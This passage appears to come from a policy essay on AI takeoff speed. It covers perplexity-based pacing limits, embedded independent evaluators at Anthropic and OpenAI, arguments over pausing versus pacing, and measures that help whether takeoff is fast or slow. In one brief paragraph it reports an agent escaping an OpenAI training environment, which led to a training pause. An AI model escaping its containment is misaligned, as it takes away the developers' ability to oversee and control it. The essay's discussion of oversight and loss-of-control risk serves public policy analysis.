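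Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's scores too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomed a shared measure but objected that this one misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity is measured after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A limit on perplexity alone would push labs to do more reinforcement learning. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent a software intelligence explosion, because a model could become a much better researcher without its score changing.

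In September, an agent escaped from one of OpenAI's training environments. The company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can stop on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI argues for shared rules because a cautious company falls behind without them.

Some people who want limits favor pacing over a pause. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy researcher Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Pacing would prevent the acceleration in the scenarios without slowing current progress. That may not be enough for Lifland and colleagues, who think today's speed is sufficient to produce a superhuman researcher in 2027.

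Companies have gone furthest on visibility. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups in November, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), though it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of oversight to the inspectors that American regulators station at nuclear plants, but those inspectors have legal authority. The assessors would also need to work faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and if progress were ten times as fast, about two years of progress at the old pace would happen in that time.

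### Acting before the evidence is in

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare in advance because legal and physical safeguards can take years to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't leave every problem for a trustworthy superintelligence to solve. Some problems will arise before it exists, and some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, are feasible only before then. If the events of the 20th century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

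Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what happens if governments act on the scenario and it turns out to be wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and leave society more fragile, because a failure at any one of them would affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of misuse and accident. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a government could use its powers to slow every company except one it favours.

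Kokotajlo answers that if all research is public, outsiders can see whether the rules apply equally. That helps only if someone can also make the government change course. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement thought a president convinced that superintelligence was close would simply take over the companies. Aschenbrenner would welcome something like that, but Kokotajlo considers it one of the main dangers, because one person could end up controlling all the leading AIs.

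Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, thinks Kokotajlo's group reinforces a harmful belief in a race with China, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right, but says the group was trying to address policymakers who already think in those terms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports him on the timing by showing that American policy was already focused on slowing China's progress by January 2025, before AI 2027 appeared. But a plan written for people who believe in a race can still strengthen that belief, and a government that accepts the group's diagnosis may choose Plan B over Plan A.

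Delay also has disadvantages. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo thinks even a 10% chance of losing control would justify caution, so his argument doesn't require destruction to be inevitable. Alexander argues that growth under Plan A would still be faster than most of the plan's critics expect without it. But he is too quick to say that none of this will matter much if AI turns out to be much less powerful. Two governments would still have spent years inspecting nearly all the world's AI chips, and they might not want to give up the powers they had acquired.

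To address the risk of wasted effort, Chan and colleagues propose preparing measures now and activating them only if the evidence warrants it. For example, a law could authorise limits on automated research that apply only after independent assessors find that progress has passed a stated speed. If takeoff is slow, the limits never come into force. This works only if the assessors notice in time, and someone still has to prevent a government from declaring an emergency when there isn't one.

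### Steps that help either way

The two camps agree on some policy goals despite their different forecasts. In a 2025 joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors supported transparency, auditing and greater government capacity to understand AI, and agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. The table lists some measures that would be useful whether takeoff is fast or slow.

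| Step | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on how much AI speeds up AI research | Governments get a warning while they can still act | Governments have evidence against emergency measures |
| Better protection of models against theft | Rivals and criminals can't easily copy an automated researcher | Companies are safer from ordinary spying |
| Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production | Defences exist before AI makes an attack easier | Fewer people die in natural epidemics |
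| Government staff who can test and use AI | Officials can make decisions more quickly | Public services improve |
| Emergency plans and war games | Officials have already practised the hardest decisions | The cost is small |

The table leaves out a long pause and international control of chips because they are expensive and would bring much smaller benefits if takeoff is slow. Governments can still develop the equipment to verify an agreement without committing to one. This equipment should be among the first things they fund, because it may take longer to build than the whole takeoff in AI 2027.
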